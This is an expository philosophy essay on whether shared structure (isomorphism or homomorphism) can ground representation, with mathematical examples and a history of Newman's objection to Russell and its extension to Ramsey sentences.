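# The objection that isomorphism is too cheap to ground representation

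## Representation by shared structure

In the philosophy of mind, resemblance theories of representation are attempts to explain how a state inside a brain or a machine can stand for something outside it. Their defenders hold that inner states can do this because they share a structure with what they represent, meaning that the relations among the states match the relations among the things represented. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, traces the idea to Frank Ramsey's 1931 remark that beliefs are maps by which we steer, and most defenders still start from the example of maps. The best-known complaint against these theories is that shared structure is too easy to find. Critics now make the same complaint about claims that language models contain maps of the world.

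### How a map stands for a territory

A map of Europe with dots for Paris, Berlin and Warsaw shares a pattern with the continent, although paper and ink have almost nothing in common with cities. The Paris dot is left of the Berlin dot and the Berlin dot is left of the Warsaw dot, just as Paris is west of Berlin and Berlin is west of Warsaw. At a scale of one centimetre to 100 kilometres, the Paris and Berlin dots are about 8.8 centimetres apart and the Berlin and Warsaw dots about 5.2 centimetres apart, matching distances of about 880 and 520 kilometres between the cities.

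On this map spatial relations stand for spatial relations, but the two sets of relations need not be of the same kind. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin points to charts on which darker colour marks deeper sea. "Darker than" and "deeper than" are different relations, but for the chart to work, the order of the shades only has to match the order of the depths.

A map with this property lets its user work out facts that the mapmaker may never have recorded or even known. For example, the user can measure 13.7 centimetres between the dots for Paris and Warsaw and conclude that the cities are some 1,370 kilometres apart. The philosopher Chris Swoyer (1991) named this surrogative reasoning, because the user reasons about the map as a surrogate for the territory and then applies the conclusion to the territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*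 makes it a test for any theory of how scientific models represent. The theory must explain how work done on the model yields claims about the thing modelled, as when a doctor learns about a patient's bones from an X-ray.

A list of city names would not pass this test. Each name corresponds to one city, but the gap between two names is unrelated to the road between those cities. Artiga makes the same point about travelling from Paris to Berlin, where the traveller relies on the distances and connections between the dots as well as on which city each dot stands for.

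Only some features of a map represent anything. If the dot for Paris is red, nobody infers that Paris is red. The map's key and scale determine which features count. Isaac (2019) notes in *The Allegory of Isomorphism* that this is much harder to determine for an oil painting, where it is unclear whether the thickness of the paint represents anything. Brains and neural networks also have no key to specify which of their features represent something.

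### Terms

The *vehicle* is the item that represents, and the *target* is what it represents, whether a single thing or a whole domain. The three dots are vehicles, and the three cities are their targets. In a brain, the vehicle might be a pattern of neural activity.

A *structure* is a set of items together with one or more relations on them. Paris, Berlin and Warsaw with the relation "further west than" make one structure. The same cities with the relation "more populous than" make another, in which Berlin comes first. Strictly, a sheet of paper or a city is not a structure until someone picks out items and relations in it. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, uses this point to criticize loose talk of a map being isomorphic to Chicago, since the map might match the layout of the streets or the elevations of various districts, which are different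 structures in the same city.

An *extensional relation* is a relation treated as just the list of pairs that stand in it. For the three cities, "further west than" is then the list (Paris, Berlin), (Berlin, Warsaw), (Paris, Warsaw). If a printer inked the three dots one after another from left to right, "to the left of" and "inked before" would hold of the same pairs of dots. Treated extensionally, they would be the same relation, although one concerns space and the other time.

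An *isomorphism* is a one-to-one matching of two whole domains under which a relation holds in one exactly when its counterpart holds in the other. In symbols, let *A* be a set with a relation *R*, and *B* a set with a relation *S*. An isomorphism is a function *f* that pairs each member of *A* with exactly one member of *B*, leaves nothing in *B* over, and satisfies

*R*(*x*, *y*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*))

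for all *x* and *y* in *A*. Match each dot with its own city, let *R* be "to the left of" and let *S* be "further west than". Three dots give nine ordered pairs, counting each dot paired with itself. The relation holds of three pairs on the map and of the three corresponding pairs in Europe, and it fails for the other six on both sides, so the matching is an isomorphism. Exchange the partners of the Berlin and Warsaw dots and it no longer is one, because the Berlin dot lies to the left of the Warsaw dot while Warsaw does not lie west of Berlin.

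Isaac insists that the question of whether two things are isomorphic has no answer until we specify which relations the matching must preserve. His example is the whole numbers and the fractions. They can be paired one to one with none left over, so they are isomorphic as bare sets. But no pairing preserves their order, because there is another fraction between any two fractions and no whole number between 2 and 3.

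A *homomorphism* is a looser kind of mapping that preserves relations but may send several items to one and may leave items in the second domain unmatched. For example, suppose a sea chart shows depths under 100 metres in pale blue, depths from 100 to 5,000 metres in mid-blue, and greater depths in navy. If three soundings measure 20, 30 and 900 metres, the first two map to pale blue, the third maps to mid-blue, and none maps to navy. The mapping preserves the depth relation because whenever one sounding is at least as deep as another, its colour is at least as dark. But nobody can tell from the colours which of the two shallow soundings was deeper.

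Here, *structural correspondence* means any relation-preserving mapping between vehicles and target, exact or approximate. Writers on representation differ over how strict the mapping must be. Artiga calls it a homomorphism, but his formula requires that a relation hold between two vehicles if and only if its counterpart holds between their images, which is more than a homomorphism needs. Facchin requires only that some of the elements on each side correspond. Real maps support the weaker requirement, since they omit most of what is in the area they show.

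### What resemblance theorists claim

According to Millikan, Robert Cummins makes the strong claim in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) that a representation is simply an isomorph, and that it represents everything it is isomorphic to equally. On this view, shared structure is sufficient for content, and the vehicle's history and use add nothing to it.

Even Cummins does not rely on structure alone. His main example is a chess program that builds an internal copy of a board position during its calculations. The copy's structure determines its content, so it represents any position whose arrangement it shares. It bears on the game in progress only because the program's function at that step is to produce a match for the current board, and if the copy matches some other position, the program has made a mistake. Cummins calls what the vehicle is supposed to match its "target",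 which he thinks is determined by function, for instance by what evolution selected a mechanism to do. Millikan's own theory also combines structure and function, but she objects that Cummins separates them too much. She requires the vehicle to match its target by the particular rule that the rest of the system is built to use, whereas for Cummins an isomorph can be correct even if the system that needs it cannot use it.

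Most defenders hold the more moderate view that shared structure is one ingredient of representation among several. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, say that structural similarity alone does not make something a representation; a cognitive system must also depend on the similarity in its dealings with the target. Artiga attributes a similar requirement of use to Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, and defines a structural representation as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence to accomplish some task. William Ramsey also takes the moderate view in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). According to Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, the shared idea is that an internal model of some distant system counts as a representation because it functions as a model.

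Facchin separates two questions that underlie the two claims. The status question is why a state is a representation at all, and the content question is why it represents one target rather than another. By his account, most recent writers offer structure, along with its use, as an answer to the status question, and leave content to be settled in some other way or only by implication. Cummins is the one clear exception. An argument that structure leaves content open therefore does not count against someone who never relied on structure to fix it.

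Resemblance theorists also differ over where the structure lies. In a paper map, it lies among the parts of a single vehicle. In other cases, it lies among the different states of a system. Facchin gives the example of a computer that tracks a shop's stock. One state of the computer stands for the goods in the shop, an input stands for the goods sold, and the computer moves to a new state by subtraction. If the new state stands for the goods that remain, the computer's transitions parallel events in the shop, although no single state looks like a shop. Millikan's example is the dance by which a honeybee directs others to nectar. If the bee rotates its dance by twenty degrees, the direction it indicates rotates by the same angle relative to the sun. A single dance has little structure of its own, and the structure that matches the terrain belongs to the whole range of possible dances.

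### Why the idea appeals

Resemblance is attractive partly because it seems to explain content without an interpreter. The word "Paris" means Paris because speakers use it that way. Brain states cannot get their content like this, since there is no reader in the head to maintain a convention, and if there were one, its own understanding would need explaining. A match between two patterns of relations, by contrast, exists whether or not anyone has noticed it.

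The standard biological case is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region with "place cells" that are each active when the animal is in a particular spot. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe the hypothesis that the tendency of these cells to fire together mirrors the distances between locations, so that the rat carries a map of its surroundings. Place cells also fire in sequence while the rat is asleep or planning a route, and the sequences correspond to paths it could take. If the rat uses these sequences to choose its route, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think likely, it does with its neurons roughly what the traveller does with a ruler.

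Resemblance also seems to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. A walker tends to arrive with an accurate map and get lost with a bad one, and how well the map matches the terrain accounts for both outcomes. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski extend this explanation to inner representations that nobody reads.

If a state represents whatever it happens to respond to, it is hard to explain how it could ever be wrong. In the chapter *More about Error*, Cummins argues that a theory of representation must keep accuracy apart from usefulness. Mistaking a crow for a hawk wastes a little of a field mouse's energy, but failing to recognize a hawk may kill it. A quick recognition system that raises many false alarms but never misses a hawk may therefore serve the mouse better than a slower system that makes fewer mistakes. This comparison requires a notion of accuracy that is distinct from usefulness,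 and degree of structural match looks like a good candidate.

Cummins also notes that some errors are unavoidable because the whole scheme lacks the necessary structure. The Fahrenheit scale captures differences in temperature but not ratios, so 80 degrees is not twice as hot as 40, and no choice of reading on the scale can correct this. A resemblance theorist can say exactly which relation in the target has no counterpart among the vehicles. But the account presupposes a target, because a map's accuracy depends on what it is supposed to be a map of, and in Cummins's own theory function determines that.

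### Maps in activation space

The same idea applies to artificial neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple units. Each unit takes on a number, its activation. The *activation space* of a layer is the space of all possible patterns of activation across its units, with one dimension per unit. In a layer of three units, each pattern is a point in ordinary three-dimensional space. Large models have thousands of units per layer, so the space is impossible to picture, but distances in it obey the same formula as in three dimensions.

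Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a three-unit layer responds to the name "Paris" with the pattern (1, 2, 4), to "Berlin" with (5, 5, 4) and to "Warsaw" with (7.4, 6.8, 4). If these patterns are plotted as points, Berlin is 5 units from Paris and 3 from Warsaw, and Paris is 8 from Warsaw. These distances are very nearly proportional to the real distances between the cities, so the plot resembles a map of them. No single pattern does, and the network may never produce all three at once. As with the bee's dance, the structure lies in the relations among the possible vehicles.

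Neuroscientists already treat similarities between activity patterns as evidence about what a system represents. *Anxiety about the internal* describes a growing field that uses such similarities to bring together computational models and measurements of brain activity and behaviour. A map-like arrangement in a trained network is, by itself, evidence only that relations have been preserved, not that anything in the network uses them. But the neuroscientists' approach is easily extended to treat the arrangement as the network's own map, or as part of a *world model*, an internal structure said to preserve the relations of some domain and to guide behaviour about it.

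The objection is that structural correspondences hold between almost any two domains, so such a correspondence cannot by itself make anything a representation, and that even when something is a representation, the correspondence cannot determine which of the many domains with a matching structure it represents.

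## Building an isomorphism between any two domains of the same size

The mathematics behind the objection is a construction that takes only a few lines. Let the target be a set *B* with a relation *S*, and let the vehicles be a set *A* with the same number of members. Choose any one-to-one matching *f* from *A* to *B* that leaves nothing over. Then define a relation *R* on the vehicles by this rule:

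*R*(*x*, *y*) holds exactly when *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) holds.

For *f* to be an isomorphism, *R* must hold of two vehicles exactly when *S* holds of their partners. Every pair meets this condition because it is the definition of *R*. The proof uses no fact about the vehicles except their number.

In *Structure and Categoricity*, Button and Walsh (2015) call this the push-through construction and count it among the simplest observations in model theory, the branch of logic that studies structures. Newman (1928) had already used the same fact against Bertrand Russell in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*.

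### Four activation states and four cities

Suppose a network layer with two units produces four patterns of activation, *a* = (3, 1), *b* = (2, 4), *c* = (1, 3) and *d* = (4, 2). Let the target be Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Cairo with the relation "further north than". This relation holds for six ordered pairs, because Oslo is north of the other three cities, Berlin is north of Rome and Cairo, and Rome is north of Cairo.

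Suppose we match states with cities by drawing lots, and *a* gets Rome, *b* gets Oslo, *c* gets Cairo and *d* gets Berlin. The rule then gives a relation *R* that holds of (*b*, *d*), (*b*, *a*), (*b*, *c*), (*d*, *a*), (*d*, *c*) and (*a*, *c*). Of the sixteen ordered pairs of states, counting each state paired with itself, *R* holds of these six and fails for the other ten, just as "further north than" does for the corresponding cities. The four states under *R* are therefore isomorphic to the four cities in order of latitude.

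*R* puts the states in the order *b*, *d*, *a*, *c*, and it is hard to find anything in the activations that corresponds to this order. Neither unit's activation rises or falls steadily along it, and neither does any weighted sum of the two. Going from *d* to *b* subtracts 2 from the first activation and adds 2 to the second, and so does going from *a* to *c*. Any weighted sum that puts *b* before *d* must therefore put *c* before *a*, but *R* puts *b* before *d* and *a* before *c*. Weighted sums can produce only 8 of the 24 possible orders of these four patterns.

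The construction doesn't need *R* to correspond to anything because, as Frigg and Votsis (2011) explain in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, set theory treats relations extensionally, so a set of ordered pairs is enough to define one. They add that such a set would not be enough if relations had to be "natural" or "physical" in some sense.

The same states can also match other targets. From largest to smallest population, the cities are Cairo, Berlin, Rome and Oslo. If we keep the same matching and make a second list of the pairs of states that correspond to this order, the states are isomorphic to the cities ordered by size. Both lists can apply to the states at once. Button and Walsh's version works for any number of relations, with any number of places, and for functions and named items. For example, we could define the "distance" between two states as the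 number of kilometres between their cities, and the states would then reproduce every distance exactly.

### What the construction leaves free

*Structural Representation Again*, a post on the mathematical philosophy blog M-Phi, separates two claims that are easy to confuse: that the vehicles match the target under some relation or other, and that they match it under a particular relation specified in advance. The post traces the trivial result to the words "there are relations such that". The construction proves only the first claim.

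Isaac makes a similar point using the whole numbers and the fractions. Someone could define a new order on the fractions by copying the order of the whole numbers. This would not show that the two are isomorphic as ordered sets, because the question was about the orders they already had.

In the example, success is certain because we can define *R* afterwards. Someone looking for a match may also be able to choose which vehicle goes with which item, or which vehicles to consider at all. How much each of these freedoms helps depends on the structures involved.

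### A vehicle relation drawn at random

Suppose someone settles the vehicle relation before looking at the target, by tossing a coin for each of the sixteen ordered pairs of states. There are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 equally likely results. To match "further north than", the result must be a strict linear order, which ranks all four states without ties. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such orders, so the chance of a match is about one in 2,700, even if the person can choose afterwards which state goes with which city. If they must choose that beforehand too, only one of the 65,536 relations matches.

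The odds that two structures of the same size are isomorphic fall quickly as the structures grow. A graph, for example, is a set of points with links between some of the pairs. Ten labelled points have 45 pairs, and each pair is either linked or not, which gives 2<sup>45</sup> graphs, or about 35 trillion. A given graph can be laid over the ten points in at most 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so at most about one labelled graph in ten million is isomorphic to it.

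The odds are even lower for symmetrical graphs, because different layouts can produce the same links. A ring of ten points looks the same after any of ten rotations, with or without a reflection, so its layouts produce only 3,628,800 / 20 = 181,440 distinct sets of links. About one labelled graph on ten points in 194 million is a ring.

These figures show that isomorphism between two given structures can be very demanding, since a complicated relation specified in advance would be unlikely to match an equally complicated target by chance. But coin tosses are only a benchmark, and the relations that researchers examine in brains and networks, such as "more active than" or "earlier than", tend to be much more orderly.

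### Simple relations

Any two strict linear orders on the same finite number of items are isomorphic. Pairing the first item in one order with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on, gives the isomorphism. Frigg and Votsis illustrate this with three people of different heights, three books of different prices and three suitcases of different weights. The three groups have the same structure under "taller than", "more expensive than" and "heavier than" respectively.

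The four activation states have relations of this kind without anyone constructing them. The first unit's activation is highest in *d*, then *a*, *b* and *c*. If we match these in order with Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Cairo, "has a higher first activation than" is isomorphic to "further north than". The second unit's activation is highest in *b*, then *c*, *d* and *a*, so "has a higher second activation than" is also isomorphic to "further north than", under a different matching. Both activation relations are physical, but we learn nothing about latitude from either match, because any quantity that takes four different values would have provided one.

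An isomorphism can be just as easy to find between infinite domains. Myers (1974), in *The Back-and-Forth Isomorphism Construction*, cites Georg Cantor's result that any two countable dense linear orders without end points are isomorphic. "Countable" means the items can be arranged in a list, and "dense" means there is another item between any two. The fractions are one such order, and the fractions whose denominator is a power of two are another. The two sets therefore match in order, even though the second omits 1/3, 1/5 and infinitely many others.

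When the relations are simple, an isomorphism is easy to find mostly because we are free to choose the matching. Suppose an experiment has already settled which state goes with which city, for instance by showing that the network produces *a* whenever it reads "Rome". Only one of the 24 possible orders of the states then agrees with latitude, so a random order would have a one in 24 chance of agreeing. With ten cities, the chance would be one in 3.6 million. A match in simple order can therefore be good evidence of a connection, but only when something other than the match itself determines the pairing.

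### Choosing the vehicles

Another way to get a match is to keep the relation fixed and search for vehicles that happen to be related by it in the right pattern. This search always succeeds if the space of possible vehicles is rich enough.

One example is the Rado graph, whose points are the whole numbers from 0 upwards. Two of them are linked exactly when the larger, written in binary, has a 1 in the position given by the smaller, counting from 0 at the right. For instance, 5 is 101 in binary, so it is linked to 0 and 2 but not to 1.

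Suppose the target is four towns on a circular railway, each with a direct line to its two neighbours. We can use 0 for the first town. The second town's number must be linked to 0, so we can use 1. The third must be linked to 1 but not to 0, so we can use 2. The fourth must be linked to 0 and 2 but not to 1, so we can use 5. The links among 0, 1, 2 and 5 now match the railway lines exactly, without any change to the rule for linking numbers.

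This procedure works for any graph with finitely many points, or with as many points as there are whole numbers. *The Random Graph* (2013), a survey, proves this from a single property of the Rado graph. For any two finite groups of points with no members in common, the graph has a further point that is linked to everything in the first group and nothing in the second, so there is always a suitable number for the next town. The survey also shows that there are infinitely many suitable numbers, so the search can find different copies of the same graph.

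A graph like this doesn't require a specially designed rule. According to the survey, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that if a coin toss decides whether to connect each pair of points in a countably infinite set, the resulting graph is isomorphic to the Rado graph with probability 1. It therefore almost surely contains a copy of every finite graph, although a random relation on only ten points is very unlikely to match a given ten-point graph.

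The contrast also holds for finite domains. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten points from a graph of 100. If the graph's links are random, each choice has about a one in 9.7 million chance of matching a given ten-point graph that has no symmetries. On average, then, the larger graph contains about 1.8 million copies of the smaller one.

Similar universal structures exist for many other kinds of relation. *The Random Graph* states Roland Fraïssé's theorem that one exists whenever a class of finite structures meets certain conditions. The main condition is that any two structures that share a part can be joined along that part within a larger structure of the same class. Finite linear orders meet the conditions, and their universal structure is the fractions in their usual order.

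Distances in activation space are a more familiar case. In a Euclidean space, distances obey the ordinary rules of geometry. A Euclidean space with at least *n* − 1 dimensions contains an exact copy of every Euclidean arrangement of *n* points. This is because if we slide the arrangement until one point is at zero, the other *n* − 1 points are the tips of *n* − 1 arrows from zero, which together span at most *n* − 1 dimensions. Three points always fit in a plane, and four in three-dimensional space, however many dimensions they came from. The activation space of a layer with 4,096 units therefore contains a copy of every such arrangement of up to 4,097 points.

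Some patterns of distance don't fit into a Euclidean space of any number of dimensions. Suppose three farms lie at the ends of three one-kilometre roads that meet at a junction, so that any two farms are two kilometres apart by road. In a Euclidean copy, the junction would have to be the midpoint of the straight line between each pair of farms. The second and third farms would then both have to be at the same point, one kilometre from the junction and directly opposite the first farm, although they are supposed to be two kilometres apart.

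The vehicles a system could have also differ from those it does have. The activation space contains all these arrangements as sets of possible patterns, but a network that reads four city names may produce only four patterns in response. If we compare only these four patterns with the cities, we can no longer choose the vehicles, and the distances between the patterns either match the distances between the cities or do not.

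### Homomorphisms

Many resemblance theorists require only a homomorphism. In the usual mathematical sense, this is a mapping where, if a relation holds between two items in the first domain, its counterpart holds between their images in the second, though the converse need not be true.

A mapping can preserve a relation and still be worthless. For example, a sea chart might use darker colours for deeper water but be printed entirely in navy. Whenever one sounding is at least as deep as another, its colour is at least as dark, because navy is at least as dark as itself. The mapping from soundings to colours therefore preserves the relation, but the chart gives no information about depth. This is a constant map, which sends everything to one item. It preserves any relation, provided that the counterpart relation holds between that item and itself.

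Empty relations have the same effect. If a relation holds between no two items in the first domain, there is nothing to preserve, so every mapping out of that domain is a homomorphism. For example, if a network ran for only a second, none of its states occurred more than an hour before another. Any assignment of those states to cities therefore preserves the relation "occurred more than an hour before", whatever relation between the cities is its counterpart.

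Between these extremes, one-way preservation is still easy to achieve. There are 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 ways to assign one of the four cities to each of the four states if states may share a city. If we rank the states by first activation, with the relation "at least as high as", and the cities by "at least as far north as", 35 of these assignments preserve the relation, or more than one in eight. Four of the 35 are constant maps, and only one is an isomorphism.

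If a mapping only has to preserve links in one direction, the target can have many links that the source lacks, even when the mapping is one-to-one. Consider an endless chain in which each point is linked only to its two neighbours. *The Random Graph* proves that the chain's points can be matched one-to-one with all the points of the Rado graph so that every link in the chain corresponds to a link in the graph. But every point in the Rado graph has infinitely many links, and only two of them correspond to links in the chain.

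An obvious remedy is to require two-way preservation, the "if and only if" in Artiga's formula. Equal colours would then have to mean equal depths, which rules out the useless all-navy chart that the one-way condition accepts. But the two-way condition also rules out ordinary charts that sailors could rely on. If soundings of 20 and 30 metres are both pale blue, the first is coloured at least as dark as the second even though it is shallower.

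Even two-way preservation is trivial if we can define the vehicle relation after assigning the states. For example, we can assign *a* and *b* to Oslo and *c* and *d* to Cairo, then define *R* to hold only from each of *a* and *b* to each of *c* and *d*. *R* then holds from one state to another exactly when the first state's city is further north than the second's. The construction no longer needs domains of equal size, because several states can share a city.

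However, a homomorphism does not always exist. If the relations are fixed and strict, four states ordered in a line cannot be mapped homomorphically onto three cities ordered from south to north. Two of the states would have to map to the same city, which would then have to be further north than itself.

### Approximate matches

Real maps contain errors, so a theory of representation has to allow for some mismatch, but the more it allows, the more likely accidental matches become. There are 65,536 possible relations on four states, and 24 of them match "further north than" perfectly. If one of the sixteen pairs may be wrong, 336 of them match, and the chance that a random relation matches rises from about one in 2,700 to one in 195.

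The effect is much greater for larger structures. At most about one random graph in ten million exactly matches a given graph of ten points. If up to five of the 45 pairs may be wrong, each way of laying out the graph allows 1,385,980 patterns of error, counting the case of no error. The chance of a match then rises to at most about one in seven. The true figure is lower because different layouts with different errors can produce the same graph. Still, a match that gets 40 of 45 pairs (89%) right is far weaker evidence than that percentage suggests if someone could pick the best of 3.6 million matchings.

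What counts as a near miss also matters. The three farms and their junction have no exact Euclidean copy, but the corners and centre of an equilateral triangle come close. With the junction at the centre, one unit from each farm, the farms are about 1.73 units apart instead of two. The distances between farms are 13 per cent too short, but they still correctly rank above the distances to the junction. If only the ranking matters, *n* − 1 dimensions are enough for any *n* places, whether or not their distances are Euclidean. One can start with *n* points that are all equally far apart and adjust the distances very slightly until they are in the required order.

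### How much each restriction costs

| What is fixed | What remains free | How easy a match is |
|---|---|---|
| Target relation; equal numbers of items | Vehicle relation and matching | Certain |
| Target relation, and a random vehicle relation on the same number of items | Matching | About 1 in 2,700 for an order of four; at most about 1 in 10 million for a given ten-point graph |
| Strict linear orders on both sides, with equal finite numbers of items | Matching | Certain, with exactly one matching that works |
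| Order of four cities, a random order of four states, and the matching | Nothing | 1 in 24 |
| Links of the Rado graph | Choice of points and matching | Certain for every finite graph |
| Distances in a Euclidean space of at least *n* − 1 dimensions | Choice of points and matching | Certain for every Euclidean arrangement of *n* points |
| "At least as" orders of four items on both sides, preserved one way | Mapping, which may be many-to-one | 35 of 256 mappings |

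In the objection, "any domain" thus means any domain of the same size as the vehicle's. Finite domains are the same size if they have the same number of items, and infinite domains are the same size if their items can be matched one to one. The whole numbers and the points on a line, for example, cannot be matched this way. The target may have relations of any kind and number, provided that the vehicle relations can be arbitrary lists with as many places as their counterparts in the target.

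If some vehicles may be left out, there only need to be at least as many vehicles as target items. *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma*, an earlier post on M-Phi, states the result in this form. It calls the mapping an elementary embedding, which would mean that every first-order statement true of the target is also true of the vehicles. That is guaranteed only if no vehicles are left over. If we add a fifth state that is matched with no city and stands in no relation to the other states, "Of any two different items, one comes before the other" is true of the four cities but false of the five states. The four matched states are still an exact copy of the cities.

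The number of items in a domain depends on how someone divides it. Four separate activation patterns are easy to count, but continuously varying activity can be divided into as many states as one likes. In such cases, even requiring enough vehicles excludes very little.

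## From Newman's objection to Russell to theories of representation

The construction came into philosophy through an argument about perception. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell claimed that we can know only the structure of the world outside our minds. The mathematician Max Newman replied the following year that, if so, we can know only how many things that world contains. Newman was criticizing a theory of knowledge, but later philosophers used similar arguments against theories of reference, computation and representation. These arguments do not all work equally well.

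### Russell's claim

Russell wanted to explain how we can know about events that nobody perceives. When several people look at a table from different sides, their perceptions fit together, roughly according to the laws of perspective, as views from around a single centre. Russell did not believe this was a coincidence, so he inferred that other, unperceived events surround the same centre and also belong to the table. Newman compares this to finding a large white screen on which some treatment brings out red marks. If the marks on a few treated patches all fit one set of concentric circles, it is reasonable to think the circles continue across the rest of the screen.

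To work out what the unperceived events are like, Russell assumed that different perceptions have different causes. If we hear two notes of different pitch at once, two different stimuli must have reached the ear. Notes form a series from low to high, so the stimuli must also form a series, ordered by some property that varies with pitch. But we cannot tell from the sounds what that property is. In *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*, Votsis quotes Russell as saying that the relations in physics "merely correspond" to the relations we see, in a way that preserves their logical properties.

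Newman found this view attractive and thought it could give a clear meaning to questions such as whether matter consists of atoms. His example was the London Underground. The best way to describe its whole network of passages, halls and tunnels is to draw a plan of each station and then a map on which each station is a single dot. In this sense, the Underground "consists of atoms", namely its stations. Whether matter has the same kind of structure is a real question, and Newman thought the evidence suggested that it does.

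### Newman's reply

Newman objected to the word "only". If we know only the structure of the external world, we know that some relation gives unperceived events a certain structure, *W*, but we do not know which relation it is. The construction guarantees such a relation for any collection with the right number of members. We could therefore discover nothing further about the events except their number, and the question about atoms would be trivial.

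Newman describes a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and no other pair is acquainted, so acquaintance forms a ring. Four people make six pairs, which gives 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible patterns of acquaintance, and only three of them are rings. Saying that acquaintance forms a ring among these people therefore rules out 61 possibilities, but saying only that some relation does so rules out nothing, because we can always list pairs that form a ring, regardless of who knows whom.

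Russell could have avoided the problem by naming the relation. Newman took it to be "causal continuity", which connects adjacent events in a causal process. But if we know what causal continuity is, we know something about the external world besides its structure, and if we do not, the phrase is just a label for whatever relation produces *W*. Newman also considered limiting the claim to "real" or "important" relations, but concluded that neither would save Russell's theory.

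Newman suggested that Russell give up the claim that we know only structure. We would have to understand directly what it means for two unperceived events to be near each other or to overlap in space and time. Claims about the structure of events under that relation could then be true or false. Newman thought this would create difficulties for Russell. We learn what nearness is from our own perceptions, and we would have to extend the concept to events inside an atom. And if we can know one relation directly, it is unclear why we could not know other things about the external world in the same way.

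### What Russell conceded

Russell replied in a letter dated 24 April 1928. He agreed that his statements that we know nothing about the physical world except its structure were "either false or trivial", and said he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed. He explained that he had not meant what he had written, and that he had always assumed that perceptions and unperceived events belong to one continuous space and time, and that a relation he called co-punctuality could hold between them. Events are co-punctual if some region of space-time is common to them all. Russell thought that we can perceive this relation among our own perceptions, so we would know more about the relation than its structure.

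This is close to the amended theory that Newman had described and, from later parts of the book, suspected Russell really wanted. But Russell admitted that he had not worked out how far co-punctuality would answer Newman's objection. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, complain that he never explained how we could know such a relation. His 1927 theory did not allow direct knowledge of relations between perceptions and physical events, but he apparently allowed it afterwards without changing the rest of the theory.

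Philosophers disagree about how much Russell gave up. Votsis (2003) writes in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that Russell admitted his mistake and abandoned pure structuralism in his later work. Landini (2018) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that Russell never changed his mind. His case depends partly on a remark in Russell's letter that a claim about the number of events is less trivial than it seems if the number is finite. Landini thinks Russell meant "not finite".

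His reason involves well-orders, which are linear orders in which every non-empty group of items has a first member. The number of items determines the structure of any finite linear order, and so of any finite well-order, but not of an infinite one. For example, we can put the whole numbers in their usual order or move 0 to the end. Both are well-orders of the same items, but only the second has a last member. Russell had assumed infinitely many well-ordered events when he constructed the points of space-time, so Landini concludes that Russell believed he had already avoided the objection.

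There is little evidence for the missing word. Landini acknowledges that Russell corrected the typed letter by hand without adding a "not". The remark also makes sense as written, because a finite number of events would be a fact about the universe that we could not learn from logic alone. An infinite number of events would not have answered Newman either, since his construction also works for infinite collections. Landini's claim, however, is about how Russell understood the objection, and Russell may have misunderstood it.

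Landini makes a better case when he turns to Russell's assumptions about causes. Russell held that several external events may cause the same perception but that different perceptions must have different causes. This claim is about how events and perceptions are connected, and we can accept it without knowing what the events are like in themselves. Pashby (2015), in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, also thinks that Russell had the means to answer Newman. He asks why Russell neither changed his theory nor replied in print if he thought the criticism was fatal. He answers that Newman had found an ambiguity in how Russell stated the theory, and that Russell could resolve it because he already believed that we perceive some relations.

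The letter is better read as a partial concession than as a surrender or a complete defence. Russell withdrew the claim that we know only structure, but he still held that we know mostly structure and that we know at least one relation in some other way.

### Ramsey sentences

Votsis says that Newman's paper went almost unnoticed until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it in 1985. They restated Russell's position using a device named after Frank Ramsey. Suppose a scientific theory Θ has observational terms *O*<sub>1</sub>, …, *O<sub>n</sub>*, such as "fever", and theoretical terms *T*<sub>1</sub>, …, *T<sub>m</sub>*, such as "virus". We can write the theory as

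Θ(*O*<sub>1</sub>, …, *O<sub>n</sub>*; *T*<sub>1</sub>, …, *T<sub>m</sub>*).

Its *Ramsey sentence* replaces each theoretical term with a variable:

∃*X*<sub>1</sub> … ∃*X<sub>m</sub>* Θ(*O*<sub>1</sub>, …, *O<sub>n</sub>*; *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X<sub>m</sub>*).

In words, there are properties and relations connected with each other, and with what we observe, in the way the theory describes. The observational terms keep their meanings, but we are no longer told what the theoretical terms refer to.

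For example, suppose Ann and Ben have a fever and Cal does not. Someone proposes that people have a fever exactly when they carry a virus of type V. This theory's Ramsey sentence is that there is some relation *X* and some property *Y* such that people have a fever exactly when they stand in *X* to some unobservable thing with *Y*. To make it true, we can choose any electron in the Sun, let *Y* be a property that only this electron has, and let *X* relate only Ann and Ben to it. The Ramsey sentence is then true even if Ann and Ben have sunstroke.

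If the theory adds that no two people carry the same virus, we need two electrons instead of one. But if it adds that everyone who carries a virus of type V has a rash, it implies that everyone with a fever has a rash. We can see that Ann has a fever but no rash, so the Ramsey sentence is false whatever *X* and *Y* we choose.

Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, gives the general result that a Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has an empirically correct model with the right number of theoretical items. A model is a set of items and relations that makes every sentence of the theory true. It is empirically correct if it agrees with the facts about observable things, and it has the right number of theoretical items if their number equals the number of unobservable things in the world.

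Ketland uses this result to correct a common account of Newman's objection. As the case of Ann's rash shows, a Ramsey sentence requires the theory to fit everything observable, which is a demanding condition. Beyond that, it adds only a claim about the number of things in the universe. The philosopher John Worrall, for instance, was therefore wrong to write in 2007 that, according to Newman, a Ramsey sentence amounts to little more than this claim about number.

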